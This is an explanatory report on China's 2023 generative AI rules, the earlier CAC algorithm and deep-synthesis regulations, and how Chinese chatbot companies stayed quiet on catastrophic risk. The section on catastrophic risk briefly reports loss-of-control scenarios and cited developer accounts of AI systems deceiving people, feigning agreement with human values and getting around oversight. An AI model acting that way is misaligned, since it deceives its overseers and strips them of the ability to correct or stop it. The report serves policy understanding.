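# Chinese AI companies, China's 2023 generative AI rules, and catastrophic risk

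## Chinese chatbot developers and the catastrophic-risk debate of 2023

In 2023 several Chinese companies launched chatbots to rival ChatGPT, and the Chinese government issued the world's first binding rules specifically for generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request. These rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had published them with six other government bodies on 13 July. They deal mainly with what a chatbot may show the public and the checks a company must pass before the public can use its product.

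In the same months, people were arguing, most loudly in the United States and Britain, about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the London-based Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Chinese companies building the same kind of system did not make that case to their own government.

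Chinese scientists spoke more openly about catastrophic risk than the companies did. Some signed the extinction statement released by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) count those signatures among the things that made AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. The idea was therefore available in Chinese from people the government listened to, but the companies still did not use it as a reason for regulation.

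Part of this may be ordinary Chinese practice. Executives dominate the American debate on AI policy, whereas Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, according to Sheehan (2024) in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a silent company sees no danger or sees one but has no safe way to talk about it.

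"Silence" here refers only to the argument that a government should treat catastrophic risk as a main reason to act on AI. Individual engineers and managers may well have worried, and one company, Zhipu, signed an international safety pledge in May 2024. The state's position has also changed since then. In September 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks.

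### The companies

Baidu runs a search engine and describes itself as "a leading AI company with a strong internet foundation" (Baidu, 2024). Robin Li and Eric Xu founded it in 2000, and Li still heads it. Its chatbot, Ernie Bot, opened to invited testers on 16 March 2023. Ernie Bot is built on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce language from a very large body of text. The first version of that model dates from 2019, according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023). Baidu's shares fell 10 percent on launch day amid reports that the company had prerecorded its live demonstration, then gained 14 percent the next day, after bank analysts had tried the product and liked it.

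Alibaba is an online-shopping and cloud-computing group. Jack Ma led the 18 people who founded it in 1999, according to Alibaba Group's *More Than Two Decades of Track Record of Innovation*. Its cloud division unveiled the model Tongyi Qianwen, later versions of which are called Qwen, on 11 April 2023 (Alibaba Cloud, 2023). Alibaba planned to add the model to existing products, such as its workplace messaging app DingTalk and its voice assistant Tmall Genie. At the launch, Daniel Zhang, then chief executive, spoke of "a technological watershed moment", according to the German broadcaster DW's report *Chinese tech giant Alibaba to release ChatGPT rival*. Zhang was referring to a business opportunity, in which the model would draft proposals and emails and change how people work and live.

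Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded the start-up Zhipu in 2019 to turn the work of their Knowledge Engineering Group into products. By August 2023 it had more than 400 employees, according to its chief executive's slides, *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* (Zhang, 2023). The company now calls itself Z.ai abroad, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. Zhipu launched its chatbot, ChatGLM, on 14 March 2023. The same day, it released a much smaller version, ChatGLM-6B, that anyone could download and run on a consumer graphics card. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) recall in *ChatGLM* that the response was far greater than the developers had expected.

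Zhang's slides describe Zhipu's ChatGLM as the first chatbot model available in China, while KrASIA says Ernie Bot was first. ChatGLM came first by two days, although both products were still in testing.

Tencent, owner of the messaging app WeChat, built the Hunyuan model. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, began outside testing of its chatbot Doubao in August 2023. SenseTime, known for image recognition, unveiled SenseChat on 10 April, one day before Alibaba unveiled its own chatbot, as reported in TechNode's *Alibaba rolls out ChatGPT alternative* (2023). Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023, too late for it to compete that year. In January 2025, its reasoning model R1 shook financial markets. Singer and colleagues recount that within weeks Liang had been invited to meet Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping.

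In 2023, Chinese models still trailed frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which then meant above all OpenAI's GPT-4. Zhipu released GLM-130B, the model from which ChatGLM grew, in August 2022. That November, HELM, a set of tests run at Stanford University, rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020. Zhang's slides put ChatGLM at 54 percent of GPT-4 in March 2023 and 62 percent in May, and its successor ChatGLM2 at 72 percent in June. These are the company's own scores, and the slides don't explain how it calculated them, so the upward trend is more informative than the exact figures. A year later, the gap had nearly closed on standard tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, Zeng and colleagues report 83.3 for Zhipu's GLM-4 of May 2024 and 86.4 for the GPT-4 of June 2023.

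In 2023 the Chinese developers trailed the frontier, but they were close enough that any argument about what frontier systems might do in a few years also applied to theirs.

### From ChatGPT to the first public approvals

Chinese regulators let the public use ChatGPT's Chinese rivals nine months after ChatGPT was released. *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, a set of slides by a Tsinghua researcher (Dong, 2023), is the source for the two OpenAI dates in the table. Zhang's talk has the same title. The date the final rules took effect comes from a July 2023 report in Quartz.

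| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Dong |
| 14 March 2023 | Zhipu opens ChatGLM for testing; OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Zeng and colleagues; Dong |
| 16 March | Baidu opens Ernie Bot to invited testers | KrASIA |
| 10 April | SenseTime unveils SenseChat | TechNode |
| 11 April | Alibaba unveils Tongyi Qianwen; the CAC publishes a draft of its rules for comment | Alibaba Cloud; KrASIA |
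| 20 June | The CAC publishes a list of 41 filed algorithms, Ernie Bot's among them | KrASIA |
| 13 July | The CAC and six other bodies publish the final, softer Interim Measures | Quartz |
| 15 August | The Interim Measures take effect | Quartz |
| 17 August | ByteDance begins outside testing of Doubao | KrASIA |
| 30–31 August | Regulators approve the first eight products for public use | KrASIA |

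The draft of 11 April ("the April draft") appeared on the day Alibaba unveiled its model and less than four weeks after Baidu's first test. Regulation therefore came while the companies were still launching their products and had yet to recoup most of their investment.

The approvals came late on 30 August. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone at about 11 p.m. and immediately announced it on social media; SenseTime and others soon followed. The eight successful applicants were Baidu, ByteDance (through its Douyin Group), Zhipu, SenseTime, the start-ups Baichuan and MiniMax, and two research institutions, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Five were from Beijing and three from Shanghai. Yicai's *Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance Among First Eight to Open Public Access to LLMs* reported that Alibaba had applied for Tongyi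 Qianwen but was not in the first batch, and that almost 80 sizeable models had been launched in China by then.

Getting on the list early was an advantage. Robin Li pointed out that Baidu could now collect feedback from real users on a large scale and improve its model faster, and KrASIA's reporters expected the eight companies on the list to gain a head start in market share. Baidu and Zhipu had each waited about five and a half months between first test and public opening. These companies were waiting for one regulator's permission in the spring of 2023, when the heads of Western laboratories signed a statement about extinction. The dates cannot establish whether the wait also kept them quiet about catastrophic risk.

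### Catastrophic risk and content harm

People who worry about catastrophic risk usually have three routes to disaster in mind: weapons, cyberattack and loss of control.

One fear is that a model could give attackers the expertise they lack to use a weapon. Releasing a dangerous pathogen takes materials, equipment and a good deal of specialist knowledge, and a capable enough model could provide the knowledge, step by step, to someone who would otherwise have failed. Another fear is that a model could find and exploit weaknesses in software faster or more cheaply than human hackers could. The worst cases involve attacks on the systems that run power, water or hospitals.

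Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This could happen if systems learned to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Because loss of control does not require an attacker, the experts classify it as a malfunction, and they classify weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use.

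California has since written the same routes into law. SB 53, a 2025 statute on large AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The model must also have done something specific in that incident, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, conducting a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). The threshold of 50 casualties is far below the extinction that the laboratory heads had in mind in 2023. Legislators needed a number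 that a court could apply, and in the wider debate "catastrophic" generally refers to far larger losses.

In 2023 the case for taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously rested more on argument than on incidents. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues cited developers' own reports of systems that deceived people to reach a goal, feigned agreement with human values or got around oversight, but still called the evidence inconclusive.

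Content harm, by contrast, comes from people reading a chatbot's output, such as a false rumour, an insult to an ethnic group, or an account of a political event that the authorities forbid. A regulator can look for such output by questioning the service, and the company can respond with content control, meaning rules and techniques for deciding which output the service may show the public. One such answer seldom does much harm by itself, but a single answer that helps someone build a weapon might, and it would reach one user in private. A model might also escape its developer's control before any member of the public had used it, but the Interim Measures apply only to services that companies offer to the public in China.

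The two kinds of harm overlap. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are both a dangerous capability and text that a filter can block. But a government can write strict rules about text without thinking about catastrophe, so the strictness of the Chinese rules is poor evidence of what their drafters feared.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that it appears in the terms for national security (国家安全) and cybersecurity (网络安全). It is also the word used in "AI safety", so a document about AI *anquan* may concern accidents, hackers, political stability, or all three.

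For years senior Communist Party leaders have called for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控), a phrase that has caused particular confusion in translation. If *anquan* is translated as "safe", the phrase seems to require that AI systems work as intended and that people can stop them, whereas "secure" makes "controllable" a matter of whether China or its foreign suppliers control the technology. Sheehan judges from the context that the leaders meant national security and sovereign control. An English reader who saw only the word "safe" could easily have taken the phrase as early evidence of concern about humans losing control of AI.

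Official translators have changed how they render *anquan*. When the Party leadership called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, the official English text used "safety", whereas translations of some earlier documents had used "security", as AI Safety in China noted in its review of that year. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the meaning open. Companies' statements about *anquan* call for the same caution. The "security assessment" that a chatbot must pass under the Interim Measures is an *anquan* assessment, and a developer that reports heavy spending on *anquan* may have spent the money on filters for political content.

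## How the internet regulator came to write China's AI rules

Before ChatGPT was released, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had drafted two binding regulations on algorithms, one for the software that chooses what people see online and one for synthetic media. Both grew out of the Communist Party's worries about online content. By the time chatbots arrived, the CAC had already defined the problem, written clauses it could reuse and set up a registry for algorithms.

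The CAC began as a propaganda office. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the State Council, China's cabinet, set up the CAC's predecessor in May 2011 to clean up the internet and manage online news. In 2014 the State Council gave the agency authority over online content, and laws passed in 2016 and 2021 extended that authority to cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The agency sits directly under the party's Central Committee and uses one name for party business and another for state business. Its director in 2022, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. Companies had good reason to fear the agency, which fined the ride-hailing firm DiDi US$1.2 billion in 2022.

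### Recommendation algorithms

A recommendation algorithm picks the items each user sees, usually by predicting what will hold that user's attention. By 2016 ByteDance's Toutiao, China's most popular news app, relied on one. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the company should not try to instil values in its users and that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief.

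*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes what followed. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied the same month that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms. On three consecutive days in September 2017, its website attacked recommendation algorithms, and Toutiao in particular, over vulgar content, copyright and the narrowing of what people read. In December the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later the company replaced its social-news channel with one that promoted the party's account of events. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised in public.

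Some of the complaints were about real abuses, such as misleading medical advertisements. But Sheehan concludes that the main cause was the party's desire to control the news. Since 1949 the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao used software to choose which stories to feature.

In 2019 the CAC had an industry alliance study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and in December it issued broad content rules telling platforms to use their algorithms to present "positive" information. A year later the Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the internet problems that needed rules. The CAC published a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and issued the final text on 31 December with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The regulation took effect on 1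 March 2022.

Much of the final text, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), reads like a reply to Zhang's interview. Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations". Article 11 requires them to allow manual intervention, so that front pages, hot-search lists and pop-up windows carry material in line with those values. Article 13 forbids them to generate fake news or spread news from outlets the state has not approved. Users gained the right to switch recommendations off. The maximum fine was 100,000 yuan, roughly $15,000, which is far less than a company would lose from three weeks without downloads.

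The regulation's definition of the technology includes "generative or synthetic" algorithms, though the regulation never uses the words "artificial intelligence". The CAC had therefore written generated content into its rules eleven months before ChatGPT came out.

### Workers and consumers

The regulation also covers pay, rest and prices, which have little to do with the news. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an exposé of Meituan and Ele.me, two food-delivery companies that together held 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet them. The reporting drew on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry.

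Advisers who helped draft the regulation told Sheehan that this article and the outcry had led to its clause on workers. DigiChina's translation of the August draft, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), already includes a version of the clause. The final version explicitly added the right to pay and rest. Another article of the regulation bars companies from using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. The final version also added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic conduct, which Sheehan attributes to the market regulator joining as a co-signatory.

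The clause on workers had some effect inside the companies. An engineering manager at a delivery platform told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. It is less clear whether riders' lives improved, and the police often detained the leaders of their strikes.

Information control was therefore the main aim of the early rules but not the only one. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) ranks it first, together with the political stability the party expects from it, followed by the social and economic effects of AI and then China's ambition to lead in the technology. The delivery riders' case is relevant to catastrophic risk because it shows that the CAC could take up a harm well outside its usual business once enough people were angry about it. However, that harm already had victims whom a magazine could interview, while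 catastrophic risk from AI did not.

### The algorithm registry

The 2021 regulation also created a registry of algorithms. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", a condition that Article 17 of the Interim Measures reuses as its public-opinion test. To file, the provider must send the CAC its name, the type of algorithm, the algorithm's area of use and a self-assessment report within ten working days of launch.

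The phrase comes from an earlier CAC rule on security assessments, issued in 2018. 王 and 杨 quote its definition in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a law firm's guide to filing. The definition lists forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreams and similar services, and also covers anything else that gives the public a channel for opinion or can move people to a particular action. The lawyers advise companies to read this broadly and assume that almost any information service for the public may count. The test concerns a service's influence on the public, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

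On paper, the registry was only a record, since the CAC had to accept any filing with complete documents within 30 working days. Regulators began to treat it more like a licence only in 2023. Chinese officials keep similar registers of construction projects and published books, and they had long done the same for the internet. The Ministry of Information Industry's *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法* (2005) bars anyone from running a non-commercial website without filing. The CAC had also opened a register of blockchain services in 2019.

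Sheehan offers two possible origins for the idea of registering algorithms. The legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed it in 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment he had found through a Baidu advertisement. Later, while the CAC was consulting on the 2021 regulation, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms that city agencies use. That directory lets citizens see their government's algorithms, whereas China's registry covers private companies and shows more to the state than to the public.

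When the CAC released the first batch of filings in August 2022, it published only a short, non-technical description of each algorithm. Its user manual for companies shows that it also asks which datasets they trained the algorithm on and whether the inputs include biometric data. It is unclear how much officials could do with the answers. At one early meeting, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheehan cites, ByteDance's representatives had to explain their algorithms through metaphors.

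### From deepfakes to "deep synthesis"

The second regulation began with face-swapping. In February 2019 a Chinese internet user known as "Face Change Bro" put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a 1994 television drama, and the clip went viral. Within two months a legislative subcommittee proposed a ban on using such technology to violate people's rights over their likeness. That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. The CAC responded in November with hurried rules requiring labels on fake audio and video.

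Tencent had a film studio, streaming platforms and online games, and stood to lose if officials came to see all AI-generated media as deepfakes. In May 2020 its in-house think tank, the Tencent Research Institute, argued in a report that "deepfake" was an unscientific name for the whole field and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute acknowledged the dangers of fraud, misinformation and election interference and accepted that some regulation might be necessary, but argued that the technology did not threaten the world order and that governments should not rush to regulate it.

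Chinese state media had never used the term before. In January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of a draft regulation. Sheehan could not establish how it got there, and he suspects that the term's adoption partly backfired on Tencent. Officials had been worried about face-swapping, but the regulation they wrote covers text, sound, images and virtual scenes.

The CAC explained its reasons in a note to the draft, reproduced in Chinese in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). It cited the Central Committee's 2020 instruction. The harms it described were all ones that people do with content. It said people were using the technology to spread illegal information, damage reputations and impersonate others for fraud, and warned that this could endanger national security and social stability.

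The CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry issued the final regulation on 25 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. AGORA's archive of AI laws has the full text, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Providers must keep to "the correct political direction", verify users' identities and review both users' inputs and the system's outputs. Anyone who edits a person's face or voice needs that person's consent. Generated material must carry a mark that does not interfere with its use, and also a conspicuous label if it might mislead the public. Article 7 calls for "safe and controllable" technical safeguards, but *anquan*, the word translated as "safe", here refers to information security, and the article's other items include user registration, data protection and fraud.

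Article 23 lists the technologies the regulation covers, including "question-and-answer dialogues". The CAC had thus regulated chatbots five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Where companies and scholars can act

Sheehan generalises from these cases to a model with four layers, which he calls a policy funnel.

1. Real-world causes start the process. A new product, business model or scandal creates a problem, and economic and political conditions limit the possible answers.
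2. The ideology of the party and of Xi Jinping determines whether the event counts as a problem and of what kind. Sheehan finds no sign that Xi directed the AI regulations in detail. Xi sets priorities, and nobody drafts a rule that contradicts them.
3. In the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over what to do.
4. The party and state bureaucracies turn some of those ideas into rules.

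Proposals move back and forth between the layers. Companies and scholars have the most room to influence policy in the third layer, where Tencent promoted its new term and the sociologists made the case for delivery riders. They also take part in the fourth by invitation. The CAC has less expertise in AI than in content control, so it may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some of them to write parts of it. A CAC bureau then circulates the draft to the agency's other bureaus and to the ministries, publishes it for comment, and consults the ministries again before finalizing it. Companies can join technical workshops before the draft is published and comment on it afterward.

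The people in these debates have no say over the second layer, the party's ideology, and few argue against it. Still, Sheehan found the discussion of AI unusually open in 2023, partly because the subject was technical and ministries did not yet have interests to defend.

The companies therefore had a channel to the regulator before 2023, and Tencent had used it to make AI sound less alarming. Nothing in the procedure stopped a company from using it to make AI sound more alarming. The model is less useful for judging how much influence any one participant had, because most of the drafting took place in private.

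### The CAC, MOST and MIIT

Three bodies had a claim to regulate AI, and each focused on a different part of it because their remits differed. The table draws on both of Sheehan's papers and on DigiChina's study of the CAC.

| Body | Main business | Role in AI rules to the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Online content, later also cybersecurity and data | Drafted both binding regulations; runs the registry |
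| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research and development | Produced ethics principles through an expert committee; signed neither regulation |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Telecommunications and the industrial use of technology | Co-signed both regulations; oversees a think tank that advises the CAC |

MOST had played a large part in the 2017 national AI plan and was the body that dealt with how scientists develop the technology. Of the three, it had the most natural reason to ask what a future system might be able to do, and its documents did touch on the question.

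In June 2019 an expert committee connected to the ministry issued eight principles, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019). The fifth asks for AI that is *anquan* and controllable. Here the wording is about the systems themselves, which should become more reliable, open to audit and hard to tamper with. The eighth calls for continued research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". The committee did not describe those risks or say how large they might be.

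In its ethical norms of September 2021, the same committee stated more directly that humans should keep control over AI and bear ultimate responsibility for it. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) points out in introducing its translation that the document contains no enforcement method or punishments. In March 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology, developed from a MOST draft. The opinions named AI as an area of particular concern, alongside the life sciences and medicine, and dealt mainly with the ethics procedures that researchers and developers should set up for themselves.

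Human control over AI was thus an official Chinese principle before ChatGPT, but only in documents that companies could ignore without being fined. A little of this thinking reached the binding rules. The final recommendation regulation requires companies to have a system for "technology ethics review", a requirement absent from the August 2021 draft. The deep synthesis regulation has a similar requirement, but neither regulation specifies what reviewers should look for.

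### Why the CAC reused its own tools

Although the deep synthesis regulation already covered chatbots, the CAC soon decided that it needed another. Sheehan gives two reasons. Labeling is a sensible response to fake videos but does less about text written by language models, and the regulation applied only to services provided over the internet. The CAC published the April draft less than five months after signing the deep synthesis regulation. A different CAC bureau appears to have written the draft, but it covered almost the same technologies and directed providers to the same registry.

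One advantage of building on earlier rules was speed. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding because officials can add a new regulation to it without building a disclosure system from scratch. The CAC also tends to issue rules quickly and fix them with later ones, which is easier when the later rules can refer to the earlier ones.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also had clearer legal authority to regulate chatbots as a source of online content than to regulate what a model could do inside a laboratory. DigiChina's study of the agency found that its power to make rules on its own was unclear outside online content and cross-border data transfers. Rules on a model's abilities in the laboratory would have covered matters that belonged to the Ministry of Science and Technology.

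The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has continued to build on its earlier regulations. Its *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued with three other bodies that March, cite the recommendation and deep synthesis regulations as part of their legal basis.

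## What companies objected to in the April 2023 draft and what the July text says

The CAC took comments on the April draft until 10 May 2023. The draft would have required developers to guarantee that a chatbot's answers were true, which no language model developer can do. Companies and their lawyers complained that the draft was costly and in places unworkable. In the objections on record, nobody mentioned catastrophic risk. By July the CAC and six other bodies had replaced this and several other guarantees with a duty to make an effort, and had exempted any organisation that does not offer its model to the public.

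### The two texts side by side

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the April draft into English for DigiChina in *Translation*. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contains an English version of the final text. The table compares the two versions, with article numbers in brackets.

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
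|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public in mainland China (2) | Services to the public in mainland China; organisations that develop or use the technology without serving that public are exempt (2) |
| Assessment and filing | Every provider, before it serves the public (6) | Providers whose services meet the public-opinion test; the word "before" is gone (17) |
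| Training data | "Ensure" veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (7) | Take "effective measures" to improve quality and increase the same four properties (7) |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" (4) | Effective measures, suited to the type of service, to increase accuracy and reliability (4) |
| Forbidden content | A list ending with anything that may upset economic or social order (4) | Content that existing laws and regulations prohibit; the list now includes harm to national security and to the nation's image (4) |
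| Responsibility for output | Provider is "producer of the content generated by the product" (5) | Provider is a producer of "online information content" (9) |
| Bad output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means (15) | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline (14) |
| Users' real names | Provider must collect them (9) | No such clause |
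| Information for officials | Descriptions of training data, labelling, algorithms and technical systems (17) | Explanations, plus technical and data support, during inspections (19) |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warnings, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (20) | Warnings, then suspension; no fine (21) |
| Foreign services | No separate clause | CAC can have them blocked (20) |
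| Issuing bodies | CAC | CAC, planning commission, four ministries and the broadcasting regulator |

The exemption in Article 2 is the largest change, though it may have removed less than the table suggests. In DigiChina's collection of expert reactions, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, one of the translators, was puzzled that the draft mentioned research, because every later article dealt only with providers of products and services. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call the English wording misleading and read the draft as covering research and development only where the developer also served the public. The Chinese sentence supports their reading, so the July exemption probably clarified the scope of the rules more than it narrowed it.

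Companies had good reason to want a written exemption for internal use. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, says many businesses had worried that the rules would apply even when their own staff used generative AI to work faster.

The removal of the draft's fine matters less. The fine was at most 100,000 yuan, no more than the maximum in the 2021 recommendation rules. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, count its removal as a relaxation, and the July text is more lenient on this point. But under Article 21, officials still look first to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which have their own penalties. Officials can also still suspend a service, which a company with millions of users has more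 reason to fear than the fine.

The new signatories brought new aims. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, is listed second, ahead of the ministries of education, science and technology, industry, and public security. Article 3 now gives development and security equal weight. Articles 5 and 6 encourage Chinese-made chips and software, shared computing power, the opening of public data, and new uses of AI. Under Article 16, each body supervises generative AI in its own field, so the CAC now shares oversight with the others.

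### What the final text requires of a provider

Article 7 is the first to affect a company planning a public chatbot, because it covers training. The company must use data and foundation models (large general models on which companies build products) from lawful sources. It must respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal ground to use personal information. It must also take "effective measures" to improve the data. The text does not define these measures, but technical standards were supposed to. Between May and July 2023 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, listed 48 standards it planned to write, and Sun and Zeng count three on generative AI among them.

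Article 4 sets the limits on content. Output must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must leave out whatever Chinese law already bans, such as incitement to subversion, the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and fake information. The provider must guard against discrimination when it chooses data and designs algorithms, and must not endanger other people's physical or psychological well-being. The last item is the duty of accuracy, which was softened from the draft and now tolerates some hallucination, the confident false statements that language models produce. Fujio Kawashima, a legal scholar at Kobe University, compares the two texts in detail in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025), a Japanese paper on how China balances regulation and innovation. Kawashima points out that a strict official could have read the draft as forbidding all hallucination.

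Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the output as a producer of online information content, a term that replaces one in the draft that no Chinese rule defined. The new term comes from the CAC's 2019 content rules, which were written for people and organisations that create or publish material online. Sun and Zeng find the fit awkward because the user's prompt, not the company, triggers each output. Unlike a newspaper, which decides what to print, a chatbot company finds out what its product has written only afterwards, if at all. Article 9 also requires a service agreement with each registered user, but the company cannot use that agreement to avoid this responsibility.

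If a service generates illegal content, Article 14 requires the provider to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the model, for instance by further training. The provider must also report the content to the authorities, which makes the final text stricter than the draft in this respect. If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or suspend them, keep the records and report the violation.

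The draft required providers to cut off users for kinds of misuse that included spam, malicious commenting and "writing malicious software." The final article refers only to illegal activities in general, which may well include malware. The deletion is slightly relevant to catastrophic risk because writing malware was the only dangerous technical skill that either text named.

Article 17 uses the algorithm registry's public-opinion test, so a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, noted that the final version omits the draft's wording that the provider must do this before launch. The omission gave companies little freedom, since they had been holding back public chatbots until Beijing approved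 them, as Ye (2023) reported for Reuters in *China says generative AI rules to apply only to products*. Sheehan's history for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) adds that officials withheld acceptance of a filing until the model satisfied them.

It is also hard to say how many services the narrower test exempts, because it relies on a very broad 2018 definition. By 4 September 2023, eleven companies had reportedly completed filings and received approval. Sun and Zeng could not tell whether Article 17 required all eleven to file or whether some filed just to be safe.

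Kawashima considers Article 19, which covers inspections, more lenient than the draft because a duty to provide information became a duty to explain. Sun and Zeng think it is stricter in one respect, because officials can now demand data where the draft required only descriptions. The text supports both readings. Officials can ask only during an inspection, but they can then ask for more, and they must keep what they learn confidential. Providers must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, but the article does not mention what their models can do.

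### What the companies asked for

Sun and Zeng name six companies whose views seem to have influenced the final text: Baidu, SenseTime, Xiaomi, and the computer-vision firms Megvii, YITU and CloudWalk. They also mention research institutes attached to the industry ministry, MIIT. But they reproduce none of the submissions and say only that several changes "appear attributable" to feedback from industry and legal experts. There is no public basis for saying what Megvii or Xiaomi, for example, asked the CAC to change.

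Baidu is the exception. About two weeks after the draft came out, Wu Mengyi, a Baidu vice-president, criticised it at a conference at Renmin University in Beijing. Wu argued that the demand for accurate output conflicted with how generative AI works, and that regulators should first target people who used the technology illegally. At the same conference Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at a research institute under MIIT, made a similar criticism of blanket demands for truth in training data and output. Kawashima cites both speakers from the organisers' summary. The CAC dropped the guarantee of accuracy but did not move the burden onto users as Wu had suggested, and under Article 9 Baidu is still responsible for what Ernie Bot writes.

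Objections from lawyers who advise companies are better documented. Duan, Cai and Zou (2023) published theirs in *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence* on 11 May, the day after the comment period closed. The next table compares these and other recorded objections with the July text.

| Objection | Who raised it | Result in July |
|---|---|---|
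| No language model can always be accurate | Wu of Baidu; Cheng; Duan and colleagues | Guarantee replaced by effective measures |
| Nobody can vouch for data from the open internet | Industry representatives and lawyers, according to Sun and Zeng | Guarantee replaced by effective measures |
| Retraining within three months may not work | Duan and colleagues | Deadline dropped |
| Providers should not answer for everything a user manages to extract | Duan and colleagues | Responsibility kept |
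| A ban on infringing material could shrink the supply of training data | Duan and colleagues, reporting a wider debate | Ban on infringement kept |
| Only services that can sway the public should need a security assessment | Seven Chinese scholars, according to Sun and Zeng | Accepted in Article 17 |

The objectors were most successful when they could show that a duty was technically impossible, and less so when the dispute was over who should pay or be held responsible. The change that most narrowed the filing duty matches a proposal by scholars, which is a reason not to credit the whole revision to corporate lobbying.

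Companies also had a less public way to influence regulation. More than 40 organisations, including Baidu, SenseTime, Xiaomi and NetEase, helped write the industry standards that the MIIT institute introduced that spring for assessing generative AI products. SenseTime also opened a platform on AI governance. Sun and Zeng list its subjects as cybersecurity, content tracing and intellectual property.

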